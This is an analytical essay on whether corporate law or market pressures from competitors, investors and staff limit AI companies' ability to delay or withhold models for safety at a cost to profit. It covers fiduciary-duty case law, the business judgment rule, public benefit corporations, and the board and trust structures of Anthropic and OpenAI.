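# Law or Markets: What Limits Restraint at AI Companies

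## What restraint is and what makes a constraint bind

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are large computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Some of these companies have promised to hold a model back if releasing it would endanger the public, even if withholding it hurts their business. Scholars of law and economics disagree about whether a company can keep such a promise and what would stop it. Some point to corporate law, which is usually said to oblige a company to serve its shareholders. Others think competitors, investors and employees would punish a company for holding back long before any court did. The disagreement matters for policy because a legislature could rewrite a company's legal duties without changing the other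 pressures on it.

Restraint means delaying, limiting or withholding an AI system, or paying for extra safety work, for the sake of people outside the company. For example, suppose a developer's safety team finds that a finished model can help an amateur break into computer networks, and wants three more months to test and repair it. The developer shows restraint if it waits, even though a rival expects to release something comparable within weeks.

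Real developers have made such choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The chair of the board safety committee at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, quotes the testimony and adds that the company took steps to slow its training in August 2026 while it prepared new safeguards.

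### Who decides

Shareholders put money into a company in return for shares, which entitle them to part of the profit and usually to a vote. They elect a board of directors, which makes the largest decisions and appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior managers run the business from day to day. In the three-month case, the managers would probably propose the delay and the board would approve or reject it. Shareholders would normally have no vote on the delay, though they could replace the directors afterwards.

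Because directors and managers handle other people's money, the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders. This clearly forbids them to enrich themselves at the company's expense, but people disagree about what else it requires. According to one view, shareholder primacy, directors must manage the company for the benefit of its shareholders and may look after anyone else only as a means to that end.

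It also matters whether a company is private or listed. Shareholders in a listed company can sell within seconds on a stock exchange, and the share price continuously reflects what investors think of the managers. A private company's shares belong to founders, employees and investment funds, who cannot sell so easily, but the company may have to go back to investors each time it needs money. Anthropic is moving from private to listed. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, records that its ordinary shares had no public market before the offering and that it has applied to list them on Nasdaq. The filing also describes an unusual board structure, in which a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors, so investors do not necessarily choose most of the board. The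 directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit.

### Caution that pays and caution that costs

An owner who cared only about money would still pay for much safety work. A model that leaks customers' files brings lawsuits and drives customers away, so testing for this fault may make a company worth more in the long run. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) acknowledges that developers have a profit motive for safety where the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

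Profit sacrifice is a narrower category: restraint that lowers the company's expected long-run value. The law professor Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, limits his argument to this case because, he says, nobody objects when a company does good at a profit. His example is a timber company that declines to clear-cut its land, though doing so would be legal and profitable and its managers admit that no later benefit will make up for the lost income.

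Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three-month delay loses the developer $5 billion in sales. The extra testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, and such an accident would cost the company $40 billion in damages and lost business. The delay therefore saves the company an expected $2 billion (5% of $40 billion), leaving a profit sacrifice of $3 billion. Suppose also that the accident would do $160 billion of harm to people who could never recover the money from the company. The delay spares them an expected $8 billion of harm, which does not appear in the company's accounts. On these figures, society gains from the delay, but the shareholders, purely as investors, lose.

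An outsider could make a fair guess at the lost sales. The five-point reduction in risk is much harder to estimate, because it depends on test results that only the company has and on accidents that have never happened. Someone who believed the testing reduced the risk by 13 percentage points would value the testing at $5.2 billion and consider the same delay profitable.

Managers have reasons to be vague about whether a decision sacrifices profit. Elhauge observes that they can almost always argue that a costly decision might eventually pay off, if only through goodwill, and he suspects that many claims that responsibility is profitable are made to justify decisions that are not. Courts seldom question such claims, because under the business judgment rule they do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors without a conflict of interest. But a company can also take credit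 for a sacrifice it did not make. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a powerful new model to a consortium of industry partners, under the name Project Glasswing. Paulo Shakarian of Syracuse University told Fortune (2026) that the arrangement was good brand-building as well as a safety measure. The month that Anthropic spent on defences against theft is just as ambiguous, because a stolen model could do harm but is also among the most valuable things the company owns. In its prospectus Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow it relative to competitors. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much the measures have cost.

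Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether restraint cost a company money. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) describes how the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling guns in some of its stores after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Its chief executive, Edward Stack, expected to lose a quarter of a billion dollars and said he did not care about the financial implication. Sales then grew at the stores without guns. A year after the announcement, the company reported a jump in same-store sales, and its share price rose by more than 4%. Stack may not have made the sacrifice he intended, but share prices move for many reasons, and nobody can observe what the company would have earned had it kept the guns.

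A takeover bid can expose a sacrifice of profit more directly. Elhauge argues that if a buyer known for clear-cutting offers far more than the timber company's current share price, the managers can no longer claim that leaving the trees alone is the profitable choice. The bid is still imperfect evidence, because a buyer may also pay a premium for reasons unrelated to the trees, or simply overpay.

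### Four limits and a worked example

Elhauge lists the forces that keep managers from being too generous with shareholders' money: the markets for products, capital and labour, the threat of takeover, shareholders' votes, and pay in the form of profit shares or stock options. In his account, these forces normally set the limits that matter, and law constrains managers at the extremes. The outside pressures on an AI developer can conveniently be sorted into four limits, each measured by the largest profit sacrifice the company could make before that pressure stopped it.

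The legal limit is the point at which a court would block the decision or hold the directors liable. Customers and rivals set the competitive limit. A company can give up its rents, the profit it earns beyond what it needs to stay in business, but if it gives up more, it shrinks or stops competing. Investors reach their limit when they sell their shares, refuse new money or vote the directors out. Before that point, they may value the company less: Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's legal commitment to a public benefit could lead some investors to mark down its stock. The staff limit is the point at which too many of the people who build the models leave. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) notes that rivals can lure engineers with higher pay or just the chance to build bigger systems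 sooner.

The company's room for sacrifice is the smallest of the four. Its leaders must also want to use that room. Write *L*, *C*, *I* and *S* for the limits set by law, competition, investors and staff, *W* for the most that the leaders are willing to give up, and *k* for the cost of a particular act of restraint. The act goes ahead only if

*k* ≤ min(*L*, *C*, *I*, *S*) and *k* ≤ *W*.

A binding constraint is the limit that decides what the company does, so that loosening it alone would change conduct.

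The three-month delay discussed earlier would cost $3 billion. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, the law would allow a sacrifice of $10 billion, competition $2 billion, investors $4 billion and staff $5 billion. The leaders want the delay and would pay for it. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what happens under different changes.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Law | Competition | Investors | Staff | Result |
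|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No delay |
| Legislature doubles the legal limit | 3 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 | No delay |
| Competition weakens | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Delay |
| A rule makes rivals wait too | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Delay |

The legal reform in the second row achieves nothing because the law was not preventing the delay. The rule in the last row works by lowering the delay's cost. Suppose $2 billion of the $5 billion in lost sales would have gone to rivals during the three months. If the rivals must also wait, the developer keeps that business and its lost sales fall to $3 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion saved on accidents leaves a net cost of $1 billion, which the developer can afford even though none of the four limits has changed.

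Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. A $3 billion sacrifice would be a little under a fifth of that revenue and well above the adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. Mowshowitz, an AI writer who read the prospectus closely, also concludes that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced development on its own and wants most such measures to cover the whole industry. A company in the invented developer's position would say the same, but so would one whose leaders had little wish to slow down, so the statement alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

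A decision can also have no single binding constraint. If investors in the example tolerated only $2.5 billion, the delay would require both weaker competition and more patient investors. Many decisions are also a matter of degree. At $1 billion a month, the developer in the first row could not wait three months but could wait two, and each small easing of competition would allow a few more days.

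### How the limits move

The four numbers affect one another. A company that falls behind its rivals becomes a worse investment and a less exciting place to work, so losing customers lowers the investor and staff limits too. Losing staff can also strengthen a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft quickly hired him, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein have no doubt that many of OpenAI's top researchers would have followed had he stayed there. Although the board had the authority to dismiss him, he was back as OpenAI's chief executive within a week.

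Law and markets also affect each other. Elhauge points out that unchecked hostile takeovers could force companies to maximise profit even where the law did not require it, because a company that gave up profit would attract a buyer who would stop the practice. Courts and legislatures responded by letting managers consider other interests when they resist a bid. The law also becomes stricter where market pressure weakens. Managers who are selling the company have less reason to worry about its future or their own jobs in it, so courts restrict their discretion much more sharply during a sale. The $10 billion legal limit in the example would therefore not hold if the company were being sold.

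A limit that has never mattered may therefore start to matter when other limits loosen. Suppose the developer's rivals collapse, so that competition would let it give up $20 billion, and its investors and staff come to accept a loss of $15 billion. Its leaders now want a much longer delay, which would cost $12 billion. The legal limit of $10 billion, which was irrelevant before, stops them. So if no company has ever been in a position to attempt a large sacrifice, the absence of lawsuits over excessive caution does not show that the law would allow one.

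### The rival positions

Scholars mostly disagree about which of these numbers is smallest. Roe makes the case for competition in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition*. A firm in a competitive market cannot readily take on an expensive purpose that its rivals avoid, so pressure for such a purpose has to fall on the whole industry, like a tax that every firm pays. Firms with large rents have more freedom to take on such a purpose alone.

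Fisch and Solomon put more weight on investors. They find that existing law already gives managers ample discretion over ordinary business decisions, but they doubt that managers will put other interests first while shareholders hold the votes and the capital market disciplines the company. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are more concerned with the leaders' own wishes. According to Governance Intelligence's summary of their paper, OpenAI and Anthropic have let "self-appointed mission guardians" whom investors cannot overrule decide how much profit to give up.

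The case for law as the obstacle starts from shareholder primacy. McDonnell and Rozenshtein hold that where safety and profit conflict, the norm in US corporate law, above all in Delaware, favours shareholders' financial return, although they concede that safety-minded managers have significant leeway in practice and that for-profit rivals would remain a problem under any legal form. Leo Strine, a longtime Delaware judge, thinks it is naive to expect for-profit corporations to do anything but seek profit, and that this illusion endangers the public. Elhauge, by contrast, reads the law as never having given managers an enforceable duty to maximise profit. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, to whom Elhauge replied in *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests*, want a stricter law than that, one that would let corporate leaders consider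 other people's interests only so far as doing so maximises value for shareholders.

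## The legal duty to shareholders and how much sacrifice it forbids

People who see law as the obstacle to restraint reason roughly as follows:

1. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public.
2. Those duties require directors to make the shareholders' investment as valuable as they can.
3. Courts enforce the duties.
4. Directors know this, so they avoid giving up profit for anyone else's sake.

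If all four claims hold, a board could not approve a three-month delay purely for the public's sake, even if it wanted to, and a legislature could remove that limit by rewriting directors' duties. Delaware judges largely accept this account of what directors owe and to whom, but they enforce it much less than they would have to for the argument to hold.

### Whose interests directors serve

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use the duty to shareholders to require restraint. He sued Meta's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes. He argued that sensible investors spread their money across many companies, so directors who serve shareholders must not earn profits by damaging the rest of the economy. Institutional investors, which usually hold shares in many companies, owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded stock. McRitchie alleged that Meta put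 users' attention ahead of their safety, and he contrasted the $5 billion it said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

The argument would matter a great deal for an AI developer. Suppose that, in the hypothetical case of a delay that costs the developer $3 billion and spares outsiders $8 billion of expected harm, half of that harm would fall on other listed companies, such as banks whose networks an attacker breaks into. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company would lose $150 million on its shares in the developer but avoid $200 million in expected losses on the others, so it would favor the delay for purely financial reasons.

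In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), the judge dismissed the suit. He held that directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one company, so they have no duty to protect the fund's $200 million. He relied partly on a 1986 case about the sale of the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's directors had favoured a bidder who promised to support the price of notes that the company had recently issued to its shareholders. Many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty by protecting them as noteholders.

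Laster took the harm to outsiders seriously but thought state corporate law was the wrong way to address it, because a company that disliked a duty to outsiders could incorporate in another state. He also cited a warning by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that an investor who owns shares in every competitor in an industry may gain when they all cut output and raise prices, which hurts customers.

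The ruling concerns what shareholders can force a board to do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) distinguishes this from what a board may choose to do, and argues that the opinion's broad wording unfortunately blurs the two. Laster himself accepts that directors can consider the economy and society when deciding what will make the company valuable in the long run. He observes that a company whose conduct makes it a pariah will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

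Delaware judges do not accept the duty to shareholders as an excuse for breaking the law, even when the violation would earn the company more than the fine. If a legislature prohibited the release of untested models, directors who knowingly released one to make money would breach their duty of loyalty to the company.

### What *Dodge v. Ford* decided

The best-known statement that directors must pursue profit comes from a lawsuit over the Ford Motor Company's dividends. The company made a profit of about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and ended it with more than $52 million in cash. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, then stopped the special dividends, cut the price of a car from $440 to $360 and planned a large expansion, including a smelter on the River Rouge near Detroit. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned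 10% and had started making their own cars, sued to force a dividend and halt the expansion.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court calculated that Ford's price cut gave up at least $48 million, since the company could have sold its cars at the old price. The court concluded from Henry Ford's testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public. It accepted incidental generosity, such as a hospital for employees, but objected to a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense. It wrote that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the ...", and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end.

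The order was milder than this language. The court made the company pay the dividend but let the expansion go ahead, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, finds this combination odd because the judges trusted the board to decide what to build but not how to pay for it.

Scholars have argued about the profit sentence ever since. Rhee (2023) calls it gratuitous. M. Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago (abstract on Legal History Blog, 2007) thinks teachers often misread the case as a rule that directors must maximise shareholders' wealth. In his view, wealth maximisation is a standard that directors should follow, but courts protect many decisions that depart from it.

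Roe doubts that Ford was being charitable. Ford had captured about 90% of his part of the car market. He needed the new factory to protect that monopoly, and he paid the famous wage of $5 a day to keep his assembly line running and unions out. He could have told the court this, and the judges were sympathetic to such a defence. But saying openly that he was pursuing monopoly profit would have angered his workers and customers, so he talked about doing good instead. If Roe is right, the leading case on profit sacrifice involved little or no sacrifice, and Ford lost because he would not admit his profit motive.

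### The duty in Delaware

A Michigan decision does not bind Delaware's courts. Their nearest equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), about craigslist, a website that carries most of its classified advertisements for free. Its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to preserve the site's culture of public service even after their deaths, so they adopted a plan that would have made it very costly for eBay, a minority shareholder, to increase its stake. The court held, in a line that Roe quotes, that protecting other interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". It struck down the plan but did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

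Strine, who led both the Court of Chancery and the Delaware Supreme Court, has been the most forceful defender of the view that the law requires directors to treat shareholders' welfare as their only end. In articles from 2012 and 2015 that Laster draws on, he argued that directors may help others only as a means to that end. He looked to regulation to protect workers and the environment because it does so more directly.

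Since retiring from the bench, Strine has become more sympathetic to reforming company law, though he still reads current Delaware law the same way. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) treats AI as one of many technologies developed by companies that could either improve lives or do massive harm. He draws lessons from the earlier ones for outside regulation and for companies' own governance.

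Lynn Stout, then a law professor at UCLA, denied that the duty exists. In a debate summarised in *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), she argued that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule that directors should maximise shareholders' wealth. In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Bainbridge (2022) disputes her account of the doctrine and defends the case.

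Strine and Bainbridge have the stronger argument about what Delaware directors are supposed to do. Stout's exchange with Macey came before *eBay*, and Laster's survey of the state's decisions finds the same principle throughout. But those decisions require directors to maximise value over the long term, with no fixed deadline, and boards and judges can seldom be sure what will be profitable in ten years.

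### How the business judgment rule protects a board

Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues. Most of directors' freedom comes from the standard of review being more lenient than the standard of conduct.

Suppose a shareholder in the invented developer sues over the three-month delay. The court first asks whether the directors had a personal interest in the decision. If most of them owned shares in a rival that would gain from the delay, they would probably have to prove that the delay was fair to their own company. The court then asks whether they informed themselves before deciding. A board that read the test results and heard from both the safety team and the sales team should have little difficulty meeting this test. The court also asks whether the directors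 acted in good faith, honestly trying to serve the company.

If the shareholder cannot raise a serious doubt on any of these points, the court presumes the decision was proper and does not ask whether it was wise. According to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the shareholder must then show either bad faith (an intent to do harm or a deliberate neglect of duty) or waste (an utterly irrational decision).

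Whether the hypothetical delay pays for itself depends on how much the extra testing reduces the risk of an accident. A court would not hold a trial to decide whether five or 13 percentage points was the better estimate. The directors would win if they honestly believed the higher figure, even if they were wrong.

The same rule can protect opposite decisions. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell a business for the equivalent of roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, which left about $60 million more for the other shareholders. The retirees sued and lost. Laster adds that the directors could just as lawfully have given up the $60 million and let the retirees keep their shares, so long as they believed that treating retirees well would make current employees work harder and stay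 longer.

The protection has gaps. When a board resists a takeover, judges ask whether its response was reasonable. Once a board decides to sell the company for cash, it must get the best price for shareholders. It cannot justify a lower price by citing long-run benefits, because those shareholders will have no stake in the company's future. The rule also gives little protection to directors who say openly that they are not trying to benefit shareholders at all.

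### How much sacrifice the law permits

Elhauge concludes that the business judgment rule in effect lets managers sacrifice profits, whatever judges say about the duty, because managers can nearly always predict a long-run payoff. He also reads *Dodge* narrowly, noting that the court never described profit for shareholders as the directors' only duty. Roe agrees that the opinion as a whole endorses shareholder primacy less strongly than its famous passage suggests. But he notes that most analysts still regard it as one of the main rulings in favour of shareholder primacy, so critics have to explain it away.

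Elhauge and Strine differ little in practice. Both would expect a court to side with a board that has a plausible long-run business reason for its decision. They disagree about a director who openly says that a decision will never be profitable and that she supports it anyway. Strine would say she has breached her duty, while Elhauge would let her sacrifice a moderate amount of profit. Courts rarely have to choose between these views because directors rarely say such a thing.

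What the directors say and the circumstances in which they act can therefore matter more than the size of the sacrifice, so the legal limit is not really a sum of money like the $10 billion in the invented example. Ford gave up $48 million, four-fifths of the previous year's profit, yet the court let him continue the expansion. A much smaller sacrifice could fail in court if the directors disclaimed any benefit to shareholders, or if the company were up for sale.

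Weiss (2026) applies this law to AI startups and concludes that the directors of an ordinary corporation can take safety and ethics seriously. Much safety work pays for itself, so directors can usually justify caution as good business. A startup can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue over particular decisions. Investors in startups seldom sue founders anyway, because they depend on their reputation to get into the next deal.

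These protections have limits. Promises not to sue are enforceable only if they are narrow and reasonable, and they do not cover a director who intentionally breaches the duty of loyalty. Weiss thinks this would include a director who deliberately sacrifices shareholders' wealth for safety. The reluctance to sue depends on investors belonging to a small community and expecting to deal with each other again. It will probably offer less protection once a developer lists on a stock exchange and strangers can buy its shares.

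Weiss also warns that misrepresenting to investors how a company weighs safety against profit could be securities fraud. This creates a dilemma for an ordinary corporation's board if it intends to lose money for the public's benefit. Telling investors so would supply the kind of admission that made Ford's defence fail, but calling the decision profitable while believing the opposite may deceive them. An ordinary board can still do a great deal for safety without facing this problem, as long as it honestly thinks that caution may be profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to reduce the legal risk of a large, acknowledged sacrifice by becoming public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people outside the company.

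### Duty and power

Besides being owed a duty, shareholders in an ordinary corporation elect the directors and are normally the only people who can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. Creditors can sue on the company's behalf once it is insolvent, but Laster explains that even then the directors owe them no duties as creditors. Customers and employees are protected by their contracts and by other laws. Someone injured by a carelessly released model might win damages from the company, but could not sue the directors for failing to put safety ahead of profit.

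A law requiring directors to consider the public interest could therefore change very little. Directors who delayed a product would have a good defence in court, but shareholders who lost money on the delay could still vote them out.

Lawsuits matter most to shareholders who lack the votes to remove a company's leaders. The Dodge brothers could not outvote Ford's 58%, so they had to rely on his legal duty to them. eBay was in the same position at Craig Newmark's craigslist. Where shares are widely held, investors who dislike a board's generosity can replace it without proving that anyone broke the law. A founder with firm control of an AI company need not fear an election, but his legal position is closer to Ford's or Newmark's if he openly runs the company for someone else's benefit.

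Law and markets partly overlap as limits on restraint, because investors who threaten to vote out a cautious board are applying market pressure through a right that corporate law gave them. The law can also give that right to someone else. Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity when McRitchie sued but held a majority of the votes, because the shares reserved for insiders carry ten votes each. At Anthropic, the trust can elect most of the board. Neither arrangement requires changing what directors owe to shareholders.

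Some of the distinction remains, though, because customers can move to a rival and investors can refuse new money without a vote. Weiss argues that people who control a startup's funding, computing power or expertise can influence it even when outsiders hold the formal power, because the outsiders may give in rather than watch the company fail. Redistributing votes would deal with the threat of dismissal but leave these other pressures in place.

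### Boards that believe they are bound

Directors might still avoid sacrifice because they think the law forbids it, even if no court would punish them. If lawyers tell a conscientious director that her job is to maximise value for shareholders, she may vote against the three-month delay and never discover how little legal risk there was in approving it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have at least talked as though the duty mattered. Weiss quotes Anthropic's explanation, when it announced its trust, that corporate law's main ways of holding directors accountable push them towards shareholders' financial interests. When OpenAI set up its earlier structure, with a nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' returns, it said its mission would come first even if investors lost some or all of their stake. Weiss considers the fear of lawsuits largely overstated. Both companies nevertheless chose unusual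 structures that can make it harder to raise money, which suggests that their founders took the problem seriously. This evidence is limited because such announcements are also good publicity, and founders designing a company are in a different position from directors deciding whether to release a product.

Directors can also use a legal duty as an excuse. Meta's directors did not deny that they managed the company for the value of Meta alone, and argued that Delaware law required it. A legal brief cannot show whether they believed this and were held back by it, or wanted to run Meta that way regardless.

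In 1932 the law professor E. Merrick Dodd argued that companies ought to serve society as well as shareholders, against his colleague Adolf Berle, who stressed the duty to shareholders. Berle conceded in 1954 that Dodd had won, though Laster reads him as meaning that managers' attitudes had changed while the law had not. According to Roe, large American manufacturers in this period faced little competition and shared their profits with their workers. Managers were thus more generous under the same legal duty, which is rough evidence that the duty itself is not what holds boards back. Beliefs about the duty could still have played a part, since managers in the 1950s may have thought the law allowed them more than their successors do. If a mistaken belief is what stops an AI company's board today, though, better legal advice could correct it without a new statute.

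## AI companies whose charters allow profit sacrifice

OpenAI and Anthropic offer a partial test of the claim that law prevents restraint. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors may openly give up profit without predicting that the company will recover it later. If the duty to shareholders was what prevented restraint, loosening it should have made these two companies noticeably more willing to hold back.

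### What a PBC's directors must do

The charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC) is its founding document. It sets out the rights of each kind of share and names the public benefit that directors must balance against the interests of shareholders and of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

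Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a board could give profit a weight of 20% and the other two interests 40% each. In the hypothetical case of the three-month delay, a PBC's directors could record in their minutes that waiting would cost shareholders an expected $3 billion and spare outsiders $8 billion of harm. An ordinary board that wrote this down would be creating evidence against itself. But the PBC's directors could also release the model at once despite the same figures, because their duty allows them to sacrifice profit without requiring it.

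Courts review the choice very lightly. The directors win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. At OpenAI, even directors who failed this test would owe no damages unless they had a conflict of interest.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion meant a stake of $7.6 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so Anthropic's stock market listing made it much easier to bring a suit, but not to win one. The people the public benefit is supposed to help cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty on the basis of that benefit.

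For these reasons, many scholars doubt that the PBC form can hold directors to a mission they would rather abandon. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned article in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports this doubt and adds that the form may be nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary corporations who consider people other than shareholders.

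The PBC form still matters where an ordinary board has least protection, as when directors admit to sacrificing profit or sell the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty. A PBC's board could have weighed the public's interest against the price. Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed this difference in duties in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling that Gadinis quotes in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026). It held that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of PBCs must balance that goal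 against other interests.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. Its five classes of share separate the right to profit from the right to vote. The table draws on Anthropic's prospectus and on Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

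| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
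| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust fills four of the seven board seats. It has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. Four were in office in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

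Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so their power lies mainly in choosing directors. They have not always chosen outsiders. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, among the trust's four directors in April 2026. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If the trustees wanted a three-month delay and the managers did not, the trustees would have to find directors willing to overrule the managers.

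The founders hold a single Class F share that lets them choose the other three board members and decide most other shareholder votes. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public investors can sell their shares but cannot vote out a board they find too cautious.

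The trust is not permanent. Before the listing, a large majority of shareholders could rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They could not establish how large the majority had to be. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of the relevant votes before November 2025, and mentions another route, through majorities of the founders and of the investors who held preferred shares. Anthropic's legal advisers called the arrangement a failsafe for shareholders and said the required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful.

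The listing seems to have taken the power to overrule the trust away from investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule it if the employees join them. Public investors who wanted to remove the trustees would therefore need the support of both the founders and the staff, many of whom own shares.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a company that outsiders could invest in. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control of that company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had to approve the change. OpenAI dropped the proposal after talks with them.

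Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and appoints all its directors. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and staff own 47%. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the foundation can together remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the foundation chooses the replacements.

OpenAI's charter is stricter than Anthropic's. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If the three-month delay counted as a safety question, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully consider the lost $3 billion. On all other questions, they must balance competing interests as usual.

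The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Normally, though, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is the official who testified that it had twice asked for a delay. A request is milder than an order to halt, and these two don't show what would happen if the managers resisted.

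Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries that the many directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which should reduce that temptation for him. However, the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, so its directors still have an incentive to favour profit, which would give them more money to distribute to causes they favour.

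At OpenAI, unlike at a typical PBC, the attorneys general can act for the public if the foundation neglects its mission, although Fried and Reiter doubt that they will have the will, the means or the political influence to do so. The attorneys general could also agree to looser terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the agreement.

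Private citizens, such as Elon Musk, have much less power to enforce a nonprofit's mission. Musk helped found and fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. It also did not address how much profit a PBC may sacrifice, since Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had become too commercial.

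### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of these structures expect those in charge of the mission to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think they may also go too far in pursuing it. The "mission guardians", as they call OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees, choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. A company cannot tie guardians' pay to how well they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure that the way accountants measure profit. Guardians may therefore cost investors a great deal of money and still damage the mission.

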